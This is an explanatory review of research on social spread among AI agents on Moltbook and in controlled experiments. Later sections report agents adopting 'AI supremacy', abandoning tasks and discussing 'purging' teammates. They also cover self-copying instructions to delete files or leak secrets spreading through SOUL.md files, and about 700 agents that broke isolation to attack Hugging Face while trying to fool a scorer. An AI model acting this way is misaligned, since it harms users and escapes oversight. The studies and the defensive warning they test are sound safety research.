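Moltbook had lobster imagery before anyone founded a church there. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. Moltbook was originally called Clawdbook, its welcome post came from an agent called ClawdClawderberg, and some agents addressed one another as "moltys". Price and colleagues found 116 posts in the submolt m/crab-rave that consisted entirely of lobster emoji. An agent that read these names before writing about religion already had claws, shells and moulting in its context.

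OpenClaw's files also encourage the subject matter. In the standard version of SOUL.md that Lewis found in 2026, the agent reads that it is "becoming someone" and isn't a chatbot. Agents lose their context between sessions and depend on files for continuity, so a creature that sheds its shell and survives is an obvious image for them. These shared influences could lead many agents to welcome a lobster religion, or even invent similar ones, without any persuasion.

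Shared instructions can make a phrase common without agents copying it from each other. Moltbook's instructions gave agents the phrase "my human", and before the outage, phrases like it appeared in 17.2% of content, over thirty times the share for Crustafarianism. Agents may also have picked up the phrase from each other.

A shared theme makes the lobsters in Crustafarianism likely, but agents wouldn't independently invent the same installation command. Those that repeated it must have got it from the church's posts, its website or their owners, so the command spread through either persuasion or human direction.

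Human direction could mean that the owner told the agent to start a lobster religion, told it only to do something entertaining, or wrote it a personality that led it to start one. The owner's claim contradicts the first possibility but not necessarily the others. The founder's irregular posting times are weak evidence for any of them. It is much more plausible that people helped the religion spread later, since it was famous outside Moltbook and any owner who enjoyed the joke could send an agent to join.

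The evidence for persuasion between agents is a small amount of independent posting and a handful of repeated installation instructions, both of which could have come from owners. Most likely, the site's theme supplied the imagery, one account did most of the preaching, and press coverage brought in owners and their agents. Persuasion between agents probably played a small part at most. How much the founding agent's owner contributed is unknown.

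Researchers could measure the effect of the lobster theme by giving several hundred isolated OpenClaw agents the site's original instructions, asking each to invent a religion, and counting how many choose lobsters or moulting. A second group would get the same instructions with the names changed to refer to, say, owls. If lobster religions were common in the first group and rare in the second, the names would be enough to explain the imagery. To find out whether agents converted each other, researchers would need logs of what each real agent had read, and what its owner had told it, before it first mentioned the church.

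## What spread across Moltbook as a whole

Crustafarianism made up only a small share of what agents posted on Moltbook. Several teams have studied the site's posts in bulk to find out whether agents copied each other's phrases, changed after contact or developed local ways of writing. Like the researchers who studied Crustafarianism, they had to rely on public data.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues described Chirper.ai, a similar network that predates Moltbook. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) put Chirper.ai at about 65,000 agents, which ran on preset models over a period of months and had no memory of their own. They put Moltbook at about 2.6 million, but that figure counts registered accounts, most of which never posted.

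### Phrases that many agents used

Yee and Koh (2026) looked for phrases that spread among 90,704 agents between 28 January and 20 February in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*. They treated a sequence of two to five words as a cascade if at least two agents had used it. The earliest post with the phrase was the seed, and later posts by other agents were adoptions. If one agent writes "memory is a garden" on Monday and another writes it on Thursday, the second counts as an adopter even if it never saw Monday's post.

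This method produced 10,323 cascades and 8.6 million adoptions, or about 95 adoptions per agent. Only six of the cascades concerned behaviour, too few to analyse. Among cascades with more than about 100 adoptions, sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so each time the size doubles, the number of cascades at least that large falls to about a third.

A few phrases were therefore far more common than the rest, but this doesn't show that agents copied them, because word frequencies in almost any large body of text have a similar long tail. The two-word minimum also allows pairs such as "in the", although Yee and Koh say they chose it to avoid such matches.

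Yee and Koh then estimated how the probability of adoption changes with the number of earlier exposures. The following values are calculated from their published coefficients, but the calculation is not in their paper.

| Earlier exposures | Estimated probability of adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 21.8% |
| 30 | 15.4% |

They call this pattern saturating, meaning that each further exposure adds less than the one before. That is true of the logarithm of the odds that their model estimates. But the probability itself climbs faster and faster up to about 13 exposures, which looks more like complex contagion. It peaks at about 22 and then falls.

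In a second model, which estimates how quickly agents adopt a phrase, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, so after five exposures the rate would be 4% of its original level. In the first model, by contrast, five exposures raise the probability of adoption about fourfold.

Both patterns could arise without agents influencing one another. A popular phrase has more users, and every agent also sees it more often, which would produce the rise in the first model. Agents inclined to use a phrase probably do so after few exposures, while agents that would never use it keep seeing it, which would produce the fall in the second.

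A shared model could also account for many of the phrases. Yee and Koh consider five-word matches unlikely to arise independently, but such matches are much more likely among agents that run on the same model. If a model uses a certain five-word phrase in one post out of a thousand, about 50 of 50,000 posts by agents on that model will contain it, even if the agents have no contact with each other. Yee and Koh couldn't test this because their data didn't record which model each agent used. Isolated agents could provide a control, as they could for the lobster theme.

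Some of the repetition was automated. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 57.2% of posts in the site's first month were commands for a token-trading system called mbc-20. Agents published 356,389 of these posts on 9 February alone, 96% of that day's total. The commands share long strings of text because the system requires a fixed format. Yee and Koh's study period includes that day, and they don't report filtering out such posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed a similar surge of token posts before they looked for copied ideas.

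### Interaction without lasting change

An agent influenced by others should write differently after interacting with them. Li, Li and Zhou looked for such changes in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

For each comment an agent made on a post, the researchers compared that post with the 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the agent had picked up something from the post, its later posts should have been more similar to it than its earlier ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, because a topic that becomes popular everywhere can make an agent's writing more like a post it never read.

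On average, agents moved no closer to the posts they had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with the control.

Li, Li and Zhou ran a similar test using votes. They divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and picked out the best-scoring and worst-scoring 30% in each block. The next block was neither more like the best-scoring posts nor less like the worst-scoring ones, and the results were almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random.

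The site as a whole didn't converge either. Its average subject matter settled within days, but individual posts remained varied. Agents with at least ten posts were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

These are good tests of lasting change in what an agent writes about, but they could miss a brief influence. For example, an agent's posts might normally have a similarity of 0.1 to the post it commented on. If it then copies that post's idea once and scores 0.9, the average over 20 posts rises by only 0.04.

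The comment test also works only for unusually active agents, because filling both windows takes 40 posts and the average author in the data wrote between seven and eight. Li, Li and Zhou found that the more an agent posted, the less its writing drifted, so the agents that qualify may also be the least likely to change. Two accounts also wrote 18% of all comments, and an account that comments tens of thousands of times in a few days can hardly become more similar to everything it comments on.

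Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting leaders. For each day, they ranked agents with PageRank, a measure that gives an agent a higher score when other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. But the period was short, and the number of active agents grew from 19 on 28 January to more than 23,000 a week later. Lasting leaders might have needed more time to emerge.

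Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, five of those had comments that named an account or post, and only one had valid recommendations. They conclude that the agents lack a shared social memory. The invalid recommendations support this, but the 30 unanswered posts are weak evidence, because an agent that doesn't answer may still know who is popular. Feng and colleagues found that 65.6% of all posts in the first month received no comments, about the same share as for these 45.

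### Upvotes, templates and hostile threads

Feng and colleagues found more signs of social behaviour. They combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts and 3.2 million comments from 27 January to 28 February.

Feng and colleagues tested whether upvotes encourage agents to post by identifying each agent's highest-scoring post and calculating what share of its posts came later. This share was about 60% among agents with the most karma, a running total of votes, and about 35% near the middle of the karma ranking. They conclude that approval makes agents, especially popular ones, post more.

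However, the share also depends on how many posts an agent wrote. If the highest-scoring post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the average share of posts that come after it is (n − 1)/2n. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Less popular agents could therefore have a share of about 35% just because they posted little.

The 60% among popular agents is higher than random placement can produce, since the formula never exceeds 50%. But posts from the site's busiest weeks may have attracted more votes than later ones. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, report that weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. If the highest-scoring posts tended to be early ones, more posts would come after them whether or not the votes had any effect.

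Feng and colleagues also compared posts with the public profiles in which agents describe themselves. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their profile after their highest-scoring post than before it, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the upvotes, but similarity was also falling over time regardless of votes. Many later posts may also have been token commands, which don't resemble any agent's profile. Feng and colleagues could have estimated the effect of votes by repeating the calculation around a randomly chosen post from each agent.

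Posts in many communities followed recognisable templates. In 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, software sorted similar posts into 861 groups, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. It found a pattern in 47% of the groups, and 69% of the submolts had at least one such group. These results don't show that agents learned the templates from each other. The software groups similar posts by design, and the token commands count as a template because of their fixed format.

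Agents' complaints about those commands are better evidence that they responded to what others posted. Of 886 posts about the token system in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, 305 were complaints, including one that every other post was "mint spam". Some complaints appeared in submolts that had received no token commands, so the agents who posted them, or their owners, must have learned of the commands elsewhere.

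Hostility was also more common in threads that had already turned hostile. Using a language model to label antagonism directed at another agent, Feng and colleagues found:

| Early content | Share of later comments that were hostile, after non-hostile content | After hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| The post itself | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| An early comment | 11.1% | 25.9% |

They call this contagion, but the subject of a thread could have the same effect. If a post insults a particular model, ten agents may each object without reading the others' objections. A stronger test would show agents the same post with either a hostile or a neutral first comment, chosen at random. On Moltbook, most hostile comments received no reply, and comments were hostile less often than on Reddit.

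The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An agent replying in a hostile thread may have the hostile comments in its context. Twenty posts later, its context holds other text, unless it saved something about the exchange. Agents could therefore respond to each other within a thread and still show no lasting change.

The studies also cover different periods. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, the day before the flood of token commands, and exclude any post repeated word for word more than 1,000 times. They therefore largely lack the most common template in Feng and colleagues' data.

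The two teams measured different things about upvotes, and an agent can drift away from its profile without moving towards the posts that earned votes. Li, Li and Zhou used shuffled scores as a control, which Feng and colleagues' comparison lacks, so the better evidence suggests that votes did not influence what agents wrote about. Li, Li and Zhou didn't test whether votes made agents post more often.

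### How communities came to sound different

Agents might influence each other within a community even if the site as a whole doesn't converge. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 submolts over the 18 weeks to 6 May, covering 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. They excluded the catch-all submolt m/general because its subject matter was too broad.

Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the 42 submolts and significantly less alike in eight. The submolts that converged tended to be smaller and more specialised. Posts sampled at random from all 42 became slightly more varied.

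The submolts' vocabularies also became less alike. Li, Han and colleagues measured how much word frequencies differed between each pair of submolts, and the average difference rose by about a third. Falling activity may explain part of this rise, because small samples of text differ more by chance than large ones. The researchers don't describe matching the sample sizes for this comparison.

A community can become more uniform without any member changing. Suppose six of the ten agents in a forum write about security and the other four write about unrelated subjects. Of the 45 possible pairs of agents, 15 (33%) consist of two security writers. If three new security writers replace three of the others, this rises to 36 pairs (80%). Someone reading only the posts might conclude that the agents had learned from each other.

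To separate learning from changes in membership, Li, Han and colleagues first looked at agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents gradually adapted to their community, these long-standing members should have grown more alike. Of the 31 submolts with enough such agents, most showed no convergence among them. None of the submolts that had converged as a whole showed significant convergence among these members.

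Newcomers' first posts were more similar to the other posts in their submolt (0.47 on average) than to posts in a randomly chosen submolt (0.34). This was true in 41 of the 42 submolts. Agents whose posts were closer to the community's average stayed about two days longer, an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40.

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep agents that already fit in. The result for long-standing members is good evidence that agents do not slowly adapt to their communities, although this test covered fewer agents and so was less likely to detect a small change.

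The newcomer result is harder to interpret. An agent can read a submolt before first posting there, so its first post may already reflect what it has read. An agent may also choose a submolt to suit each post, putting one about passwords in m/cybersecurity and one about poetry elsewhere, which would sort posts by subject without sorting the agents.

Li, Han and colleagues tried to rule out that first posts fitted their submolt simply because the agent's interests matched the forum's topic. Profile descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in fit, but the same result would be expected if agents adjust their writing to each forum. It would help to compare the same agent's posts in different submolts during the same week. If its style changed with the forum even when the subject stayed the same, reading the forum would be a likely cause.

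The difference in how long agents stayed may partly come from how the study measured fit. The study compared each post with the average of all other posts in the submolt that week, including others by the same agent. An agent that posts often pulls this average towards its own style, so it appears to fit in better. Agents that fitted in did post more, at 8.1 posts a week compared with 6.8 for those that didn't.

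Submolts with more newcomers also converged less. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that a stable core helps a community develop its own language. That explanation is plausible but fits poorly with the idea that convergence comes mainly from newcomers.

Li, Han and colleagues say the agents don't appear to have explicit autobiographical memory, but OpenClaw agents can save notes in their files. An inability to remember therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of gradual learning. Few agents may have saved anything about a community's style, or what they saved may have had little effect.

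### How Moltbook compares with human platforms

De Marzo and colleagues have the longest record, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents from 27 January to 6 October. They excluded 33,578 posts flooded with spam, which held about half of all stored comments, and compared the rest with published results for people.

| Measure | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent for comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 on Reddit |
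| Tail exponent for subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 on Reddit |
| Exponent for growth of upvotes with number of comments | 0.79 | About 1 on Reddit |
| Exponent for decline in new comments as a post ages | −1.23 | About −1 on Twitter |

In the first two rows, a higher exponent means that very large values are rarer. On both kinds of platform, most posts receive little attention and a few receive a great deal, but very large values are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. Interest in a post fades in a similar way on both.

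The clearest difference between Moltbook and Reddit is in upvotes. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many (10^0.79) on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out four explanations: downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes and contentious subjects.

They do not identify the cause. A fifth possibility is that the same agents comment repeatedly on large discussions but upvote the post only once. Plotting upvotes against the number of different commenters, instead of comments, would test this.

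Conversations on Moltbook were also shallow. De Marzo and colleagues found that in discussions with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies had a median length of three steps from the original post and rarely exceeded seven. As discussions grew, more agents replied to the post, but the chains hardly lengthened. Feng and colleagues put replies to replies at 0.5%.

Commenting was seldom mutual either. Feng and colleagues measured reciprocity, the share of connected pairs in which each agent had commented on the other, at 2.9%. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) cites a comparison by Williams and Ferdinand that found much lower reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit or Bluesky.

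Part of the reason may be that most agents never commented, so they couldn't return a comment. Feng and colleagues report an average of 137.8 comments per agent, which matches their total number of comments only if about 23,000 of the 148,335 agents wrote all of them.

A post on Moltbook can reach many agents at once, but agents rarely answer one another's objections or repeat ideas to one another. If agents need that kind of reinforcement to adopt an idea, Moltbook offers fewer opportunities for it than a platform where people hold long conversations.

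De Marzo and colleagues are more worried about misinformation spreading. They argue that a network with a few very large hubs has no epidemic threshold, so misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach every agent. In the theory they rely on, even an idea that rarely passes between contacts can survive if such a network is large enough.

That theory assumes simple contagion, whereas many of the agents in the adoption experiments needed several peers to adopt before they did. The figures in the table describe the sizes of discussions and communities, not how many agents each agent can influence. The heavy tails don't show that agents copy each other, because Moltbook's feed can rank posts by score, which gives popular posts more attention.

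### Who posted propaganda and how others replied

Jose and colleagues used a language model to search 673,127 Moltbook posts, exported on 5 March, for political propaganda. They defined this as political content that uses rhetorical techniques in a deliberate attempt to shape attitudes or behaviour. On a sample of posts, the model's labels matched those of two expert annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

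Political propaganda made up 7,012 posts. That is 1% of the total, but 42% of all political posts. Only 1,402 of about 94,000 agents had posted any, and a few of these did most of the work:

| Most active propagandists | Share of political propaganda posts |
|---|---|
| Top 10 agents | 24% |
| Top 50 agents | 49% |
| Top 100 agents | 61% |

More than half of the propaganda posts were in m/general, which also had most of the site's posts overall. Propaganda made up only 0.9% of posts there, but it was far more common in some small political communities, such as m/26elections, where it made up 82%.

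Most agents that posted political propaganda more than once didn't keep repeating the same message. Of the 347 that posted it repeatedly in a single community, 71 mostly reused very similar messages. Another 239 posted it in several communities, and 17 of them repeated a message from one community to another. When the same message appeared in many communities, one agent had often posted it there, so counting communities would overstate how many agents had adopted it.

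Political propaganda received slightly more comments than ordinary posts, about eight on average compared with seven. Few of the comments joined in:

| Type of post | Comments that were political propaganda |
|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 6.6% |
| Other political posts | 4.7% |
| Other propaganda | 3.0% |
| Neither political nor propaganda | 2.1% |

The political subject probably explains much of the difference between the first and last rows, since political posts without propaganda also attracted more of these comments than ordinary posts did. Under political propaganda posts, 69% of comments were neither political nor propaganda. The labels didn't record which side a comment took, so some of the propaganda comments may have argued for the opposite side.

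Jose and colleagues found little evidence that comments amplified the propaganda. They did not study how agents behaved over time, so an agent that left a neutral comment and took up the cause a week later would not appear in their results. To find out whether the posts persuaded other agents, researchers would need to compare what commenters wrote before and after reading them.

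## Ideas selected for their ability to spread between agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how far an idea can travel after researchers select it for its ability to spread. As far as anyone knows, nobody tuned the messages on Moltbook in this way. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. All four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or took part in its fellowship programme.

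The researchers start with several texts that promote an idea, give each to one agent, and score it by how much other agents adopt the idea. They drop the low-scoring texts, have a language model write variants of the rest, and repeat the test. The resulting success rates are for the best texts the search could find, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary idea would spread. A failure to spread is more informative, because the search had many chances to find a text that worked.

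### Whales and AI supremacy in a coding team

In the first setting, six agents share a software project and each gets 30 turns. Five of them take tasks from a queue, write files and message one another. The sixth is the seed. Its system prompt gives it a cause to promote, and it can only send messages.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two benign causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the dominance of AI systems over people ("AI supremacy") and the dominance of one country over the rest. For national dominance, they averaged the results for China, the United States and Germany. An agent counted as an adopter only if its final notes scored 3 out of 3 on the strict test described earlier. Coding agents otherwise have no reason to write about whale conservation, so their adoption of that cause is good evidence of influence even without an unseeded control run.

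Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 both adopted the benign causes, but generally only the Gemini agents adopted the harmful ones. In one Haiku run, the agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no email access.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers selected the benign texts on both models but the harmful ones only on Gemini. Haiku's resistance still seems real, because their earlier attempts to select harmful texts on Haiku all failed.

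The adoption test may also favour AI welfare. The AI welfare seed discusses losing one's memories, and agents are warned of a context wipe before they write their final notes. The warning reminds them of the subject just as they decide what to record. Whale welfare also spread, without this advantage.

When AI supremacy took hold among Gemini agents, they stopped working on their tasks and wrote manifestos. Seriously harmful actions were rare. An agent sent a command to the cloud system that hosted it in only one of 20 trials. Agents more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. Some of these discussions were between agents that had both started without the cause, which suggests that converts were promoting it too.

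In these runs the seed could message all five teammates, so it could have converted all of them itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a network in which the seed could reach only one teammate, who would then have to persuade the other four. Requiring this second step stopped most of the spread, though the idea got past it in a few trials.

However, the texts had been selected on the first network, where a text scores well if the seed persuades everybody directly. That procedure favours texts that make the seed persuasive and gives little advantage to texts that lead listeners to persuade others. The failure at the second hop may therefore reflect what the researchers selected for more than any general limit.

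### A chain of agents that forget each meeting

The second setting tests this by passing each idea along a chain of agents. An agent with the idea meets a newcomer, and each gets ten turns. The software then wipes both agents' contexts and leaves only their files, including SOUL.md, which goes into the system prompt. If the newcomer's files now contain the idea and would lead it to spread the idea further, it meets the next newcomer.

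The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the latest adopters. The share of meetings that succeed is an estimate of p, the probability that a carrier converts a newcomer. The idea grows only if each carrier meets more than 1/p newcomers on average.

The texts from the coding team did poorly here. AI supremacy and German dominance didn't reach the first newcomer, and whale welfare rarely lasted more than a few hops. The other three causes survived ten hops, but the agents' answers to indirect questions showed little of the original ideology, and less as the chain went on.

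Papadopoulos and colleagues then selected new texts in the chain, testing each over two hops. Some of these texts lasted ten hops with their cause mostly intact. Others spread just as well while their cause faded. One AI welfare text lost its position on AI rights and survived as a custom of treating the next mind as real. A text about American dominance became a remark that agents depend on the kind of chip and operating system they run on. The share of newcomers who adopted these texts didn't fall, so counting only adoptions would have missed the loss of the cause.

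Retelling explains part of the drift, as in the telephone chains described earlier. Agents also blended the text with the standard contents of SOUL.md, which tell them to be helpful. The texts that kept their content tended to be ones newcomers copied word for word.

The researchers also planted four actions, ranging from saving a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. For each action, selection found texts that spread among both Haiku and Gemini agents. The rate of spread dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed nearly constant. A fifth action, leaking secrets, failed completely with Haiku but had some success with Gemini.

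Haiku agents rejected every openly harmful ideology, yet they passed on an instruction to delete files when the text presented it as useful. This complicates the finding that harmful ideas spread less well, because agents may resist a harmful idea only when they recognise the harm.

The records of these meetings also show where spread breaks down:

| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of later carriers | Newcomer adopted it | Carrier failed to pass it on | Newcomer didn't take it up |
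|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, SOUL.md | not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Weighting the two lower rows by their shares gives an average success rate of about 50%, so an idea like this would grow if each carrier met more than two newcomers. When later carriers with the idea in SOUL.md tried to pass it on, they succeeded 71% of the time (55 out of 77), compared with 62% for the first agent. Later carriers had a lower success rate overall mainly because they often didn't bring the idea up. Agents that had stored it in some other file usually never mentioned it, because nothing loaded that file into the model's context at the next session.

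In a further experiment, the four action texts went through 20 hops, and the researchers deleted every file except SOUL.md between meetings. All four survived. When the researchers tested each resulting version in 50 single meetings, some altered versions of two of the texts spread better than the originals. A planted idea might therefore keep adapting after its designer stops working on it. The evidence is thin, since anyone who tests several versions is likely to find one that beats the original by luck.

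### Capability or training

Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and it also depended on the setting:

| Model | AI welfare in a coding team | AI supremacy in a coding team | Planted actions in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Haiku |
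| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Did not spread | Did not spread |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B also adopted AI supremacy. From the coding results alone, Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be harder to win over to harmful causes, but they note that the models differ in other ways.

The chain fits that explanation less well, because GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible there as Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Low capability can also look like resistance. DeepSeek scored badly on AI welfare because it didn't write to its memory file, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of ability.

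Training seems the better explanation for Sonnet's resistance. When the researchers planted an action in Sonnet's own SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. It refused even harmless actions because it treated self-copying instructions as harmful in themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar reasons and was nearly as resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty. Yet Sonnet took up AI welfare in the coding team, where the seed opened a discussion and didn't ask agents to copy a protocol into their files. Sonnet may therefore object more to self-copying instructions than to the spread of ideas.

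The selection also put Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku at a disadvantage, because the researchers had selected every text on one or both of them, which fitted the texts to their weaknesses. The researchers checked Sonnet directly by running the selection against it too, and found nothing that worked. Separating the effects of capability and training would require models of several sizes with the same training, and copies of one model with different training.

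### Idle agents, busy agents and a warning

Agents whose SOUL.md said only that their soul was not yet defined were more susceptible than those with the standard text. A vivid personality did not protect agents against planted actions, and one agent playing a pirate adopted the text in pirate English.

Agents with coding tasks spread the ideas less, mainly because the tasks distracted them. A typical carrier started up, found its project files, and did not mention the idea. The ideas also spread much less when the prompt described the contact as part of an agent social network, because agents trusted strangers there less.

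A short paragraph in SOUL.md gave the strongest protection. It told the agent that some other agents carried self-spreading ideas and that it should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, the planted actions stopped spreading. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran the selection against warned Haiku agents. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, no text spread beyond one hop. This result is much better evidence than the first because the search had access to the warned agents' replies and could adapt the texts to get around them.

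The warning probably works so well because it describes a feature all these texts share, a clear instruction to pass them on. Ideas died out without such an instruction, and the warned agent recognised it when it was there. An idea that spreads for another reason, such as helping agents with their work, might not match the description. It would also be worth testing whether warned agents still forward messages they should, such as a genuine notice about a faulty tool.

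### Consciousness, persistence and resonance

Whatever their cause, the selected texts often sounded alike. They described agents as nodes or carriers of memory, referred to resonance and echoes, and focused on consciousness and surviving a memory wipe. Selection may have kept this language because it helps ideas spread, or Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the variants, may simply tend to write this way.

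To find out, the researchers had Kimi write new texts for every cause and action without any selection. They used the original request and a reworded one with less emphasis on memory wipes. They then compared how often each theme appeared:

| Theme | Unselected, reworded request | Unselected, original request | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
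| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Invented technical detail | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as nodes to align | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

A theme favoured by selection should be clearly more common in the last column than in the one before it. No theme is, and talk of a coming unity became much rarer, so the themes were mostly present before any agent had spread anything. Much of the talk of consciousness and persistence came from the request itself, since such talk rose from 53% to 96% when the request emphasised memory wipes. That category is also very broad, because any text that has to survive a wipe will probably mention persistence.

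The habit isn't peculiar to Kimi. Six models wrote texts for the reworded request, and only Llama 3.3 70B mostly avoided the themes.

The themes may still help a little. When the researchers had a model remove them from the texts, the ideas usually spread less well, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting itself caused some of this drop, because rewritten coding-team texts that kept some of the themes also spread less well, though the drop was typically smaller. But a text promoting American dominance worked better without the themes, and some texts that were selected from scratch with the themes forbidden spread well.

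Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched two open models for a pattern of internal activity associated with the themes. When they strengthened this pattern in agents with a harmless passion, such as a love of books, the agents contacted others more often. But the researchers acknowledge that the texts used to find the pattern may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, so the pattern could represent those appeals rather than the themes.

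Similar language also appears when nobody is trying to spread an idea. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two Claude models left to talk freely tended to drift towards spiritual themes, a pattern known as the "bliss attractor". Papadopoulos and colleagues point to the frequent references to consciousness and resonance in those conversations. Nobody had seeded or selected these ideas, so the drift most likely began with a tendency already present in the model. Each copy then reads the other's replies, which can strengthen the tendency. The shared themes would then result from both a common cause and mutual influence, without either copy having converted the other.

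Agents running on different models showed the same tendency in a local imitation of Moltbook. To fill it with realistic posts, the researchers let six agents, running on two versions of Claude and on Gemini 3 Pro, write whatever they liked. The agents tended to write about consciousness, digital souls and continuity.

This drift hindered planted ideas. In one test, a planted post contained a request that newcomers save a small text file, welcome others and pass the custom on. An agent that adopted the custom wrote its own post, but it recast the custom as a long meditation on being a process, which made the practical request hard to find. The researchers found no text that could persuade a second agent through the first agent's posts. Their one partial success used a script that rewrote the agent's files, so it isn't evidence of persuasion. The result matches what they found on the real Moltbook.

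### A preference that nobody mentions

All of these ideas spread in words that a person could read and a warned agent could reject. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias can spread without anyone stating it.

They built on a finding reported in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Researchers gave one model a preference for owls and had it produce data that never mentioned owls, such as lists of three-digit numbers. After training on such data, a second model chose owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only between similar models.

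Weckbecker and colleagues used conversation instead of training. They arranged six agents in a chain, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told the first to love a three-digit number. In this model, the number 613 makes "lion" a more likely answer to a question about favourite animals. The first agent told the second about its number, the second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers discarded the conversations that named the animal, under 1% of the total, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

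Talking about any number at all could change the answers, so a control experiment used ten random numbers. The next table shows how many times more often agents named lions after talking about a lion-linked number than after talking about a random one.

| | First agent | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten linked numbers | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
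| Strongest linked number | 65.6 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

The bias weakened along the chain but persisted to the end. The first row is the fairer comparison, because the second compares the best of ten linked numbers with the average random number. Lions were also among the stronger cases. Of the ten animals tested, six still showed a significant effect at the fourth agent and three at the sixth.

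These ratios don't show how rare the answers were. The strongest number made the first agent name lions 1,386 times as often as normal. No agent can name lions more than 100% of the time, so the normal rate must be below 0.08%. With the same number, the sixth agent named lions 9.4 times as often as normal, which is still less than 1% of the time.

A second experiment tested for effects on truthfulness. The researchers picked ten numbers that raised the model's accuracy on 684 questions about common misconceptions and ten that lowered it, then ran chains of three agents. The average accuracy gap between the two sets was 1.0 percentage points at the first agent and 0.4, or about three questions, at the third. The gap at the third agent was statistically significant but small compared with the effect of openly instructing the model to be misaligned, which cut its accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.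 The version of *Thought Virus* listed for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference replaces "viral misalignment" in its title with "spreading subliminal biases", which suits these results better.

The experiment also blurs the distinction between influence and common cause. The comparison with random numbers shows that the content of the messages made a difference, so the agents did influence each other. But the messages worked only because every agent ran on a model that links 613 with lions. In a mixed population, the number could pass through agents on other models without making them like lions. The agents openly passed on an enthusiasm for the number, and their favourite animal changed as a side effect that none of them had reason to notice.

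### Seven hundred agents and one target

In July 2026, a plan that no researcher had planted spread to hundreds of agents. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but many found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reports roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

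According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

This shared predicament is a strong common cause. Agents running on the same few models and facing the same kind of impossible task could each decide to cheat without encouragement, and many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. Agents had also set up a different board about five hours earlier, so this one wasn't a unique invention.

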